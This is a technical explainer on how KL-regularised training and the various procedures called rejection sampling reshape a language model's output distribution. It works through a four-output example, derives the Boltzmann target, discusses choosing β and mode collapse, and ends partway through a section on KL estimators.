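# How KL-Regularised Training and Rejection Sampling Shape a Language Model's Output Distribution

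## Reference models, rewards and the meanings of rejection sampling

KL-regularised training and rejection sampling are two ways to get more high-scoring outputs from a language model, such as answers that people prefer, correct sums or code that passes its tests. KL-regularised training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average score, while a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the model close to its starting point. Rejection sampling, in its simplest form, draws outputs and discards those that fail, without changing the weights. Developers often use both. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of how it built its chat models, describes early rounds of training on selected samples alone and later rounds that added reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

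Either approach raises the average score, but the resulting models can differ a good deal because the methods spread probability differently over the remaining outputs.

### Outputs, the reference model and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so for any one prompt the model defines a probability distribution over whole responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) works at this level and sets aside the token-by-token process. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on training with human feedback, that many training programs do the same by treating the entire response as a single action.

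Every next-token probability is above zero, so every finite output has some probability, but sampling settings can change that. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sampled candidates at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. They therefore sampled from a narrower distribution than the model's own.

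The policy is the model being trained. The reference model is a fixed model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It can supply the probabilities that a penalty compares with the policy's, or the samples that a filter sorts, but different models can do these two jobs. The *Llama 2* team drew samples at each stage from its most recent model but penalised distance from the original policy. Some recent recipes have no penalty. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 10*, list GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the systems that omit it.

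A reward is a number that scores an output. Graded rewards usually come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes OpenAI's question-answering system with a web browser, scales its reward model's scores so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log-odds that a human labeller prefers one to the other. Binary rewards come from a verifier, which passes or fails an output. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that checks the answers to mathematics problems and codes a failure as −1, where many others use 0. The choice matters when training multiplies each update by the reward, because a reward of −1 lowers the failed sample's probability, while 0 removes the sample from the update.

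A prompt with four possible outputs is enough to distinguish the methods. An output passes if its reward is at least 0.8.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | | |
| Passes? | no | yes | yes | no | | |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A is the most common answer, and it is decent but below the pass threshold. C is the best answer, but the reference model rarely produces it. The mean reward is 0.50 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.55, and the pass rate is the combined probability of B and C, 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

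If training maximised only the mean reward, the best possible policy would produce C every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that it does not depend on a faulty reward, and that a model that can only produce C has lost something even if C really is the best answer. With the binary reward, however, always producing B, always producing C and any mixture of the two all have a pass rate of 1, so the expected reward gives no ground for choosing among them, as Dymetman (2026) observes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. In most of these methods, the reference model determines how B and C share the probability.

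### KL divergence in two directions

KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping q and p changes its value.

Take two equally good outputs. The target distribution gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms:

- KL(policy‖target) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37
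- KL(target‖policy) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(policy‖target) is the reverse KL, and KL(target‖policy) is the forward KL. The two values are close so far. If the policy moves to 0.99 and 0.01 while the target stays at 0.5 for each output, the reverse KL rises to 0.64 and the forward KL to 1.61. If the policy drops the second output altogether, losing half of the target's good outputs, the reverse KL reaches only ln 2, about 0.69, while the forward KL is infinite.

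This is why forward KL is usually called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", labels that Lambert's slides also use. Which one a method minimises depends on where its samples come from. Supervised fine-tuning samples from a fixed dataset and minimises the forward KL from that dataset to the policy. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy itself and, if the objective includes the KL penalty, minimises the reverse KL to a particular target.

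Mass-covering training covers the target distribution, but a fine-tuning dataset may contain very little of what the model could do before, so the model can still lose earlier abilities. Lambert cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues, who trained models on a navigation task and then changed the form of the directions. Accuracy under the changed rule started at 80.8%, then rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

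The reverse happens when the target gives some outputs zero probability. The filtered model is the reference distribution restricted to outputs that pass, so it gives A and D zero probability. An ordinary language model always gives failing outputs some probability, so KL(policy‖filtered model) is infinite however good the policy becomes, while KL(filtered model‖policy) stays finite. Dymetman bases much of his argument on this asymmetry.

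The penalty in KL-regularised training, KL(policy‖reference), is also a reverse KL, but it measures how far the policy diverges from the *reference model* rather than from the policy's target.

### Reference probability times a function of the reward

Most of these methods aim at a distribution of one form:

new probability = reference probability × f(reward) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The methods differ in f.

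| Method | What multiplies the reference probability |
|---|---|
| Maximising reward minus a KL penalty of strength β | exp(reward/β), which gives the Boltzmann target |
| Discarding failures | 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, which gives the filtered model |
| Raw-reward weighting | the reward itself |
| Best-of-n | a power of the output's rank, larger for larger n |

*ExpBoN* (2026) poses the problem as maximising expected reward within a fixed KL distance of the reference distribution, and traces the exponential solution to work by Csiszár in 1975. The filtered model solves a similar problem. Dymetman shows that it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model among all distributions whose samples always pass the filter.

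The use of the reward itself as the multiplier comes from *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020), which studies REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for training a policy on its own rewarded samples. When all rewards are positive, each REINFORCE update is a small step towards the current policy multiplied by the reward, and the step reduces a forward KL. The current policy matches the reference model only at the start of training, so this multiplier describes the direction of one update, not where training ends.

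*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives the rank formula for a procedure that draws K texts and keeps the one with the lowest score. The formula multiplies a text's old probability by the (K − 1)th power of the chance that a random draw scores worse, then renormalises. Ties need more care, and they are common in the four-output example because the same output can be drawn twice. The multiplier is not strictly a function of the reward, because it depends on how everything else in the distribution scores. It is also unaffected by the size of the gaps between scores, so raising C's reward from 1.0 to 100 leaves best-of-n unchanged but makes the exponential multiplier for C enormous.

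In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) place best-of-n and trained policies in a single class of reweightings of the base model. They find that best-of-n is essentially what KL-regularised training would produce after an order-preserving change to the reward, which is a good reason to compare the two procedures even though they look different.

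The scheme does not cover every algorithm's update. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) sorts reinforcement-learning algorithms by their multipliers, and most entries are the current policy times either a value or the exponential of a value. The entry for PPO, which *Llama 2* used, is the exponential without the policy factor. However, that entry describes a single update. With a KL penalty in its reward, PPO still maximises an objective whose optimum is the Boltzmann target.

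A trained model may also differ from its target distribution. Korbak and colleagues insist on separating the choice of target from the method of approximating it, since either can go wrong while the other is fine. A model that matches a bad target may produce samples much like those of a model that misses a good one, but the two problems need different fixes.

### Four procedures under one name

In this literature, "rejection sampling" can mean an exact statistical procedure, discarding failed outputs, best-of-n selection, or fine-tuning on the outputs that were kept.

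The exact procedure goes back at least to von Neumann's *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951). One of his examples turns a biased coin into a fair one. He tosses the coin twice. If the tosses agree, he rejects both and starts again; if they differ, he keeps the first. The result is exactly fair whatever the bias, but the method is at most a quarter as efficient as ordinary tossing.

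In its general form, rejection sampling needs a proposal distribution p that is easy to sample, a target q, and a constant M such that q/p never exceeds M. The sampler draws an output from p, accepts it with probability q/(Mp), and otherwise draws again. The accepted outputs follow q exactly, and each one takes M draws on average. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that q/p often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which drives the acceptance rate towards zero.

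Liu and colleagues applied the idea to language models, using the model from before preference training as the proposal and the Boltzmann target as q. Their method only approximates q. They found that M took a lot of computation, so they estimated the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled responses, and their algorithm accepts each distinct response only once.

A simpler method is to discard any unacceptable output and generate another, which Korbak and colleagues describe as "filtering (also known as rejection sampling)". It is a special case of rejection sampling in which the target is the filtered model. In the four-output example, M is then 1/0.30, and the acceptance probability is 1 for B and C and 0 for A and D. The random step therefore disappears, and nobody needs to know any output's probability.

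Nakano and colleagues use the heading "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)" for a different procedure, which draws 4, 16 or 64 answers and returns the one with the highest score from the reward model. Filtering keeps drawing until an output meets a fixed standard. Best-of-n fixes the number of draws instead and returns the best of them, even when all n outputs are bad. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* warns readers that "rejection sampling" can refer to either procedure.

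Liu and colleagues argue that best-of-n is nonetheless a special case of the statistical method, in which β shrinks to zero and only the top-scoring candidate remains. This is true within a fixed batch of candidates but not for the whole output distribution. As β goes to zero, the Boltzmann target in the example puts all the probability on C. Best-of-four can return C only if it draws C, and four draws from the reference model miss it about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

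In the remaining use, rejection sampling is a training method. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, another chapter of his textbook, describes it as generating responses, filtering them with a reward model and fine-tuning on the best. Unlike best-of-n, which only selects a response, this method changes the model's weights. After training, a user receives a single unfiltered draw from the new policy, and that draw can still fail.

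The selection rule in this procedure varies from paper to paper. The *Llama 2* team took the highest-scoring of K samples for each prompt, whatever its score. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) describes the standard practice for coding agents as dropping every run whose patch fails the tests. Both methods are called rejection sampling fine-tuning. In the four-output example, however, the highest-of-K rule adds A to the training set whenever the samples include A but neither B nor C, while the pass filter always excludes A.

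## Working out the distribution that a KL-regularised objective aims at

For each prompt, the Boltzmann target is the only distribution that maximises the mean reward minus the KL penalty. A few lines of algebra prove this and also give the odds between any two outputs and the most reward a policy can gain for a given KL divergence.

### From the objective to the target

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the reference model's probability for output y, r(y) the reward of that output, and q any distribution over outputs. The objective is

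J(q) = E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p)

where E_q[r] is the mean reward of outputs drawn from q. The penalty strength β works as a price. At β = 0.5, an extra nat of divergence (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural) is worthwhile only if it adds at least half a point of mean reward.

1. Both terms are averages over q, so they combine into one: J(q) = Σ q(y) [r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y))].
2. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm: J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
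3. The new denominator looks like a distribution, but its values do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z, so that Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β), and define target(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
4. Replacing the denominator with Z × target(y) and taking log Z out of the sum gives

J(q) = β [log Z − KL(q‖target)]

Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on q, so the policy affects J only through its divergence from the target. J reaches its maximum, β log Z, when that divergence is zero, which happens only when q equals the target.

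The proof relies only on the fact that KL is never negative, so it needs no calculus. That fact follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. Setting x = target(y)/q(y) and averaging over q gives −KL(q‖target) ≤ 0.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same optimum from a more general formula and gives the condition for it to exist, which is that Z is finite. Z is always finite if the set of outputs is finite or the reward has an upper limit. It could be infinite if the reward kept growing as responses got longer.

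In the four-output example with β = 0.5, Z is 3.468 and the maximum of J is 0.622. The untrained reference model scores 0.55, its mean reward, because its KL penalty is zero. A policy that always produces C, the best answer, has a mean reward of 1.0, but its divergence from the reference is ln 20, about 3.0 nats, so it scores −0.50, much worse than the untrained model.

The optimum is unique among all possible distributions, but a neural network with a fixed architecture may be unable to represent it. The identity still applies to the policies that the network can represent, so the one with the highest J has the smallest reverse KL to the target. A training run can stop before reaching that policy.

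### The odds between two outputs

Dividing one target probability by another cancels Z, and taking logarithms leaves a simple rule:

log[target(y₁)/target(y₂)] = log[p(y₁)/p(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The log-odds between two outputs under the target distribution are their log-odds under the reference model plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. If two outputs have the same reward, their odds are the same as under the reference model. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the target distribution, because the constant cancels in the difference.

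The reference model produces C one-tenth as often as A, so the log-odds of C against A are −2.30. C's reward is higher by 0.4. At β = 0.5, this adds 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to the log-odds, and C becomes 0.22 times as likely as A. At β = 0.1, it adds 0.4/0.1 = 4, and C becomes 5.5 times as likely as A.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Pass rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
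| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Boltzmann target, β = 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.679 | 0.464 | 0.115 |
| Boltzmann target, β = 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.364 | 0.538 | 0.0001 | 0.888 | 0.901 | 1.25 |

The most common response changes twice as β falls. It is A when β is above about 0.29, B when β is between about 0.29 and 0.12, and C below that. At β = 0.5 the most common response is therefore A, which fails the pass threshold, even if training reaches the target distribution exactly.

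### Why low-reward outputs keep some probability

D has a reward of 0, but at β = 0.5 the target still gives it a probability of 5.8%. If a developer removed D and scaled up the probabilities of the other three outputs to sum to 1, the mean reward would rise from 0.679 to 0.721, but the KL divergence would also rise, from 0.115 to 0.258 nats. At β = 0.5, the extra divergence lowers the objective by 0.071, which is more than the 0.042 gained in reward.

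A smaller β reduces the penalty for removing D, but never enough to make removing it completely worthwhile. Each output contributes q log(q/p) to the KL divergence, and the slope of that expression is log(q/p) + 1, which goes to minus infinity as q approaches zero. As probability moves away from D, the penalty per unit moved therefore grows without limit. The reward gained per unit stays fixed at the difference between D's reward and the reward of the output that receives the probability, so the added penalty exceeds the gain before D's probability reaches zero. The total penalty for removing D is still finite, as the 0.071 shows.

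At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another does not improve the objective, so r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)), the reward after the penalty, must be the same for every output. At β = 0.5 it is 0.622 for all four. C has a reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.378, because it is more common than in the reference model. D has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.622, because it is rarer.

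Any output with a finite reward and a positive reference probability therefore keeps a probability above zero, though it can be very close to zero. At β = 0.1, D appears about once in 10,000 responses.

### The most reward for a given divergence

No distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference model has a higher mean reward than the Boltzmann target. If one did, its J would also be higher, because its KL penalty would be the same, but the target maximises J. Dymetman proves the companion result that, among all distributions with a given mean reward, the Boltzmann form has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

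A cruder way to improve the reference model is to sample from it for 86% of responses and return C for the other 14%. This mixture has a KL divergence of 0.114 nats, almost the same as the target's at β = 0.5, but its mean reward is 0.613, compared with 0.679 for the target. The mixture raises the probability of only C, which is rare under the reference model. The target also raises the probability of B, which adds less divergence because B is already common, and most of the probability it adds to B and C comes from D.

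Lowering β from very large values towards zero traces the reward–KL frontier, the curve of the best attainable mean reward at each KL divergence. Dymetman shows that the slope of this curve at each point is β, measured in reward per nat. Since β falls along the curve, each additional nat adds less reward. In the example, the first 0.115 nats add 0.129 to the mean reward, and the next 1.14 nats add 0.208.

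Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared real training runs with this frontier. They used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to continue book excerpts by 24 tokens. The reward was the log-odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Because they knew the reward function exactly, they could estimate the frontier without training anything, by drawing many continuations from the original model and weighting each by exp(reward/β).

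After 2 million training continuations, the number used in the main experiments, the policies were still well below the frontier. Longer training closed most of the gap. Training could therefore approach what the formula describes, at least for a small model with a known reward, but a run of ordinary length did not reach it.

Their estimate worked only at modest divergences. Reweighting needs samples of the outputs that are likely under the target, and the reference model rarely produces those outputs when the target is far from it. Even in the four-output example, C has over half of the target's probability at β = 0.1 but makes up only one in twenty reference samples. With real text, the outputs that hold most of the target's probability may never appear in the sample.

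The frontier is also relevant to a pattern in training runs that Korbak and colleagues acknowledge their theory does not explain. Bai and colleagues, whom they cite, found that mean reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The frontier has this shape close to the reference model, where the gain in reward is approximately √(2 × variance × KL), with "variance" meaning the variance of the reward under the reference model. In the example, this approximation gives a gain of 0.142 at β = 0.5, where the true gain is 0.129, and 0.47 at β = 0.1, where the true gain is 0.34. The frontier's shape explains at most part of the pattern, because a training run need not follow the frontier.

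### From control theory to language models

The KL penalty is older than language models. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* studies systems that move randomly between states when uncontrolled. A controller can change the transition probabilities, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. A later paper by Todorov defines the total penalty at each step as a penalty for the current state plus this divergence. This makes the minimisation convex, and once the long-run value of every state is known, a formula gives the best controls.

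In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, Kappen used statistical physics to reach a related result, in which noise acts as the temperature, as β does in the Boltzmann target. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) then restated Todorov's problems as minimising a single KL divergence, which let them use approximate methods from probabilistic inference where exact computation was infeasible.

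In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to sequence models already trained on data. One model wrote melodies, and its rewards came from rules of music theory. Hand-written rules leave out much of what makes a tune good, so the researchers froze a copy of the original model and penalised divergence from it.

They also tried a simpler scheme that added the frozen model's log-probability to the reward. This is a KL penalty without the −log q term, which rewards spreading probability across outputs, so the optimum is a single output. In the four-output example at β = 0.5, the simpler objective gives A a score of 0.6 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.253, ahead of B at 0.107 and C at −0.498. The best policy therefore produces A every time, even though A fails the threshold. Restoring the −log q term makes the full Boltzmann target the optimum.

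Ziegler and colleagues applied the KL penalty to GPT-2, using rewards learned from human comparisons. They used it to preserve variety and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, they asked labellers to judge only style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues point out that earlier work stated the Boltzmann formula without deriving it. Their paper, *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, gives a proof along the lines above, but also identifies two drawbacks. The developer never writes the target down, because it is determined by the reward and a β "without a clear meaning". And since the reward scores one output at a time, it cannot express a requirement on the whole distribution, for instance that half of all generated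 texts should mention a woman.

### The reference model as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalises. The Boltzmann target has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian posterior in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior. The evidence is a hypothetical report that the output is good, and exp(r/β) is the probability of that report given the output. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the target is the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

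A probability cannot exceed 1, so this reading requires that no reward be positive. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing the target, because only differences between rewards affect it. At β = 0.5, the judge in the example always accepts C and accepts B with probability 0.67, A with probability 0.45 and D with probability 0.14. The judge accepts about 47% of the reference model's outputs, and the accepted outputs follow the Boltzmann target exactly. This is von Neumann's rejection procedure with a graded reward. At β = 0.1, the judge is much stricter and accepts about 9%.

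Training approximates this posterior by variational inference, which means choosing a family of distributions that are easy to handle and finding the member with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. The objective divided by β is a lower bound on log Z, and the gap between them is KL(policy‖target).

This reading leads Korbak and colleagues to separate the choice of target from the method of approximating it. The exponential is only one possible target. A developer whose dialogue system must never curse can choose the filtered model instead. The approximation also doesn't require training, since some decoding methods draw approximate samples from the target without changing the weights.

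*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) approximates the Boltzmann target for agents built on models that developers can reach only through an API. Developers cannot change such a model's weights, so the method runs several attempts at a task in parallel. A small separate network predicts how much reward each unfinished attempt will earn. At chosen steps, the method resamples the attempts, tending to drop those with low predicted reward and duplicate those with high predicted reward. If the predictions were exact, the weighted results would converge to the Boltzmann target as the number of attempts grew.

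They tested it on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game. It outperformed prompting and, with enough computation, models trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The experiments are less informative about how closely the samples match the target. The prediction network learns ordinary expected reward instead of the exponential average that the theory requires, and at the end the researchers keep only the highest-reward attempt, which is not a random draw from the target.

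Korbak and colleagues also make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence but aren't reinforcement learning work about as well as KL-regularised training. They infer that the divergence accounts for the success of KL-regularised training. This is reasonable evidence that the divergence matters, but it doesn't make the reward-maximising description wrong, because the identity equates the two objectives for every policy. They concede that their reading offers little help with practical choices such as the value of β.

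### Whether one best output would be enough

Some alignment researchers see no reason for a model to keep a spread of outputs. They argue that the best action is not random, so a model should give the answer that looks best given what it knows. Someone who wants the shortest path through a maze gains nothing from a distribution over several short paths. If variety is useful, the developer should reward it directly, for example by rewarding each of ten attempts at a problem for succeeding where the earlier ones failed. This doesn't require the model to stay close to web text. On this view, the KL penalty is useful during training because it keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow.

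Korbak and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that in translation or summarisation a user may care about only one output, but they see two advantages in keeping the distribution. First, developers can measure the model's uncertainty, which tends to be well calibrated in larger models. Second, the most likely output is often poor, and methods that use many samples, such as taking the most common answer from several chains of reasoning, do better. The second point partly misses the objection, because the critics want the output with the highest reward, which can be very different from the most likely one, as C is from A in the example.

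A more direct reply is that human feedback on hard questions may never be good enough to optimise without restraint, just as a Bayesian with doubtful evidence keeps some weight on the prior. Web text already contains much human knowledge and many human standards, so it is easier to build a reward model that adjusts that distribution than one that defines good behaviour from nothing. Others add that a model that predicts text well is valuable as a predictor, and that the KL penalty lets feedback select a conditional version of it.

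The two camps are partly thinking of different systems. Staying close to the original text distribution may be valuable in itself for a system that answers questions from what people have written, but for an agent that acts in the world it is at best a means to an end.

In the example, if the rewards are right, the collapsed policy, which always produces C, has an expected reward of 1.0. The expected reward of the Boltzmann target at β = 0.1 is 0.112 lower, and it returns the failing answer A about one time in ten. If C's high reward is a mistake, the Boltzmann target still produces B more than a third of the time, while the collapsed policy produces only C.

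The ratio rule supports the critics on variety. If two answers earn the same reward and the reference model makes one nine times as likely as the other, the target distribution keeps that ratio for every β. The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's variety among equally rewarded answers, and a developer who wants more variety needs another method.

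## Setting the strength of the penalty and putting it into code

The choice of β determines the distribution that training aims at. With a binary reward, a short formula gives the pass rate for each β. The implementation can also change the target, because some common ways of coding the penalty do not reduce the divergence the developer intended.

### What happens as β approaches zero

A binary reward gives the same score to every policy that always passes, and any positive β breaks that tie. The policies' J values then differ only by β times the difference in their KL divergence from the reference model. In the four-output example, the filtered model produces B five times in six and C once in six, and its divergence is 1.204 nats. Always producing B has a divergence of 1.386 nats, and always producing C has 2.996. The filtered model therefore has the highest J of the three at every positive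 β, but its J is only 0.182β higher than that of always producing B. At β = 0.001 the difference is 0.00018, which training noise can easily hide.

Dymetman proves that the Boltzmann target for a binary reward converges to the filtered model as β falls towards zero. The forward divergence, KL(filtered model‖target), also goes to zero. It equals −ln(pass rate of the target), because the target takes the filtered model's probabilities for passing outputs and scales them down by its pass rate, leaving the rest of the probability for failures. The divergence is 0.274 nats at β = 0.5 and 0.0001 at β = 0.1.

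KL(target‖filtered model), however, is infinite at every positive β, because the target always gives A and D some probability and the filtered model gives them none. This is true even at β = 0.1, where only about one in 9,400 of the target's outputs fails and samples from the two distributions would look almost the same.

The limit also depends on which reward the developer uses. The table gives the targets for the binary reward, with the mean of the original graded reward for comparison.

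| | A | B | C | D | Mean graded reward | Pass rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann target, binary reward, β = 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.633 | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.450 |
| Boltzmann target, binary reward, β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.00003 | 0.833 | 0.9999 | 1.203 |

With the graded reward, C's probability was 54% at β = 0.1 and would approach 100% as β approaches zero, but with the binary reward, no value of β can raise it above one-sixth.

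These limits describe the optimum over all distributions, but a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman argues that a small β is then dangerous. He compares two policies for a problem with five outputs, three of which pass. One policy passes 93% of the time and is otherwise identical to the filtered model. The other passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. If a network could represent only these two, the concentrated policy would score higher on the objective whenever β was below about 0.064, because the extra five points of pass rate would outweigh the penalty for its larger divergence. A small trained model in the same paper collapses in this way. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, since it assumes that memorising a few passing outputs is easier for a network than reproducing the whole filtered distribution.

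### Choosing β by a pass rate or a KL budget

Let s₀ be the reference model's pass rate on a prompt and s the pass rate of the Boltzmann target. With rewards of 1 and 0, Dymetman's formula is

s = s₀ exp(1/β) / (1 − s₀ + s₀ exp(1/β))

In log-odds, this says that the penalty strength adds 1/β to the reference model's log-odds of passing. The inverse gives the β needed for a chosen pass rate:

β = 1 / [ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(s₀/(1 − s₀))]

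The target rescales all passes by one factor and all failures by another, so its divergence from the reference model depends only on the two pass rates:

KL = s ln(s/s₀) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − s₀))

As s approaches 1, this rises to −ln s₀, the divergence of the filtered model. Here is what a 90% pass rate requires from different starting points:

| Reference pass rate | β for a 90% pass rate | KL from reference (nats) |
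|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.82 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 |

Dymetman concludes that developers should choose a target pass rate and calculate β from it. A target of 90% means the same thing for every base model, whereas the pass rate produced by a fixed β varies between them. The developer first has to estimate s₀ by running the verifier on a batch of samples from the reference model.

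Prompts differ in difficulty, but a training run usually has one β. With β set to 0.23, the target pass rate is about 90% on prompts that the reference model passes 10% of the time, about 45% on those it passes 1% of the time, and about 99% on those it passes 50% of the time. Reaching 90% on every prompt would take a separate β for each.

The other approach is to set a KL budget and let the program adjust β during training. Lambert describes the controller from Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. It computes the relative error, (current KL − budget)/budget, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × error. β therefore grows by up to 2% per update when the policy has moved too far from the reference model, and shrinks when it has moved too little. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

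A budget can be too large for a binary reward. In the four-output example, the target's divergence cannot exceed 1.204 nats. With a budget of 2 nats, the controller would keep lowering β as long as the policy stayed near the target, and any further divergence would not raise the pass rate.

Many training runs use a β such as 0.04 or 0.001, far below the values in the table. At 0.04, the target multiplies the odds of passing by e²⁵, about 70 billion. This makes the target practically the same as the filtered model for almost any prompt that the reference model can solve at all. If the trained model still fails a third of the time, it is because training has not reached the target, and lowering β further would barely change the target.

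### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

Developers often say that a KL penalty prevents a model from collapsing onto a few outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a formal result: the optimal policy cannot be deterministic, because the Boltzmann target gives every output some probability.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue almost the opposite in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). They start from the ratio rule for the odds between two outputs. Suppose the reference model produces two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the higher-scoring answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely under the target. A reward model's scores could easily differ by 0.1 for no good reason, and the lower-scoring answer would then effectively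 never appear.

When two outputs have equal rewards, their odds relative to each other match the reference model's at every β, so C remains one-fifth as common as B under the binary reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that better exploration would not change this ratio, because it is a property of the optimum.

They also checked the rule's prediction of the β at which the preference between two outputs switches. In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had 1.0. The rule predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

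Reversing the penalty to forward KL, KL(reference‖policy), does not solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then multiplies each reference probability by β/(Λ − reward), where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards therefore still keep their reference odds. With the graded reward and β = 0.1, this target gives C 74% of the probability in the four-output example, compared with 54% under the usual penalty, but it also gives D 2% instead of 0.01%. We therefore can't infer from forward KL's reputation for covering every output that it will spread probability evenly among the good ones.

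Both claims about collapse are true, because the formal result guarantees that no output disappears completely but not how much probability it keeps. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that if no reward is larger than B in absolute value, the target cannot raise or lower any output's probability by more than a factor of exp(2B/β). Rewards between 0 and 1 can be shifted to run from −0.5 to 0.5 without changing the target, which makes the factor exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, which is a real safeguard. At β = 0.001 it is about 10⁴³⁴, and a probability reduced by that much is zero in practice.

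GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a weak penalty lets small differences in a graded reward dominate the target distribution. Their argument is weaker for binary rewards, because the target is then no more uneven across correct answers than the reference model is.

One of their own experiments suggests that training can concentrate a model's output more than the target does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs, across several values of β, ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. Under the ratio rule, the target keeps the original odds between the two numbers, so unless those odds were already extreme, the other number disappeared because of how training proceeded. Any run that settled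 on 2 had reversed the base model's preference, which the target preserves. As a remedy, they propose a modified reward that changes the target so that good answers become equally likely.

Consistent with these results, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and treats the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning.

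### Estimating the penalty from samples

Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean adding up a term for every possible response. Training programs estimate it from the responses they sample instead. For a response, let r be its reference probability divided by its policy probability. The two most common estimators are

- K1 = −ln r
- K3 = r − 1 − ln r

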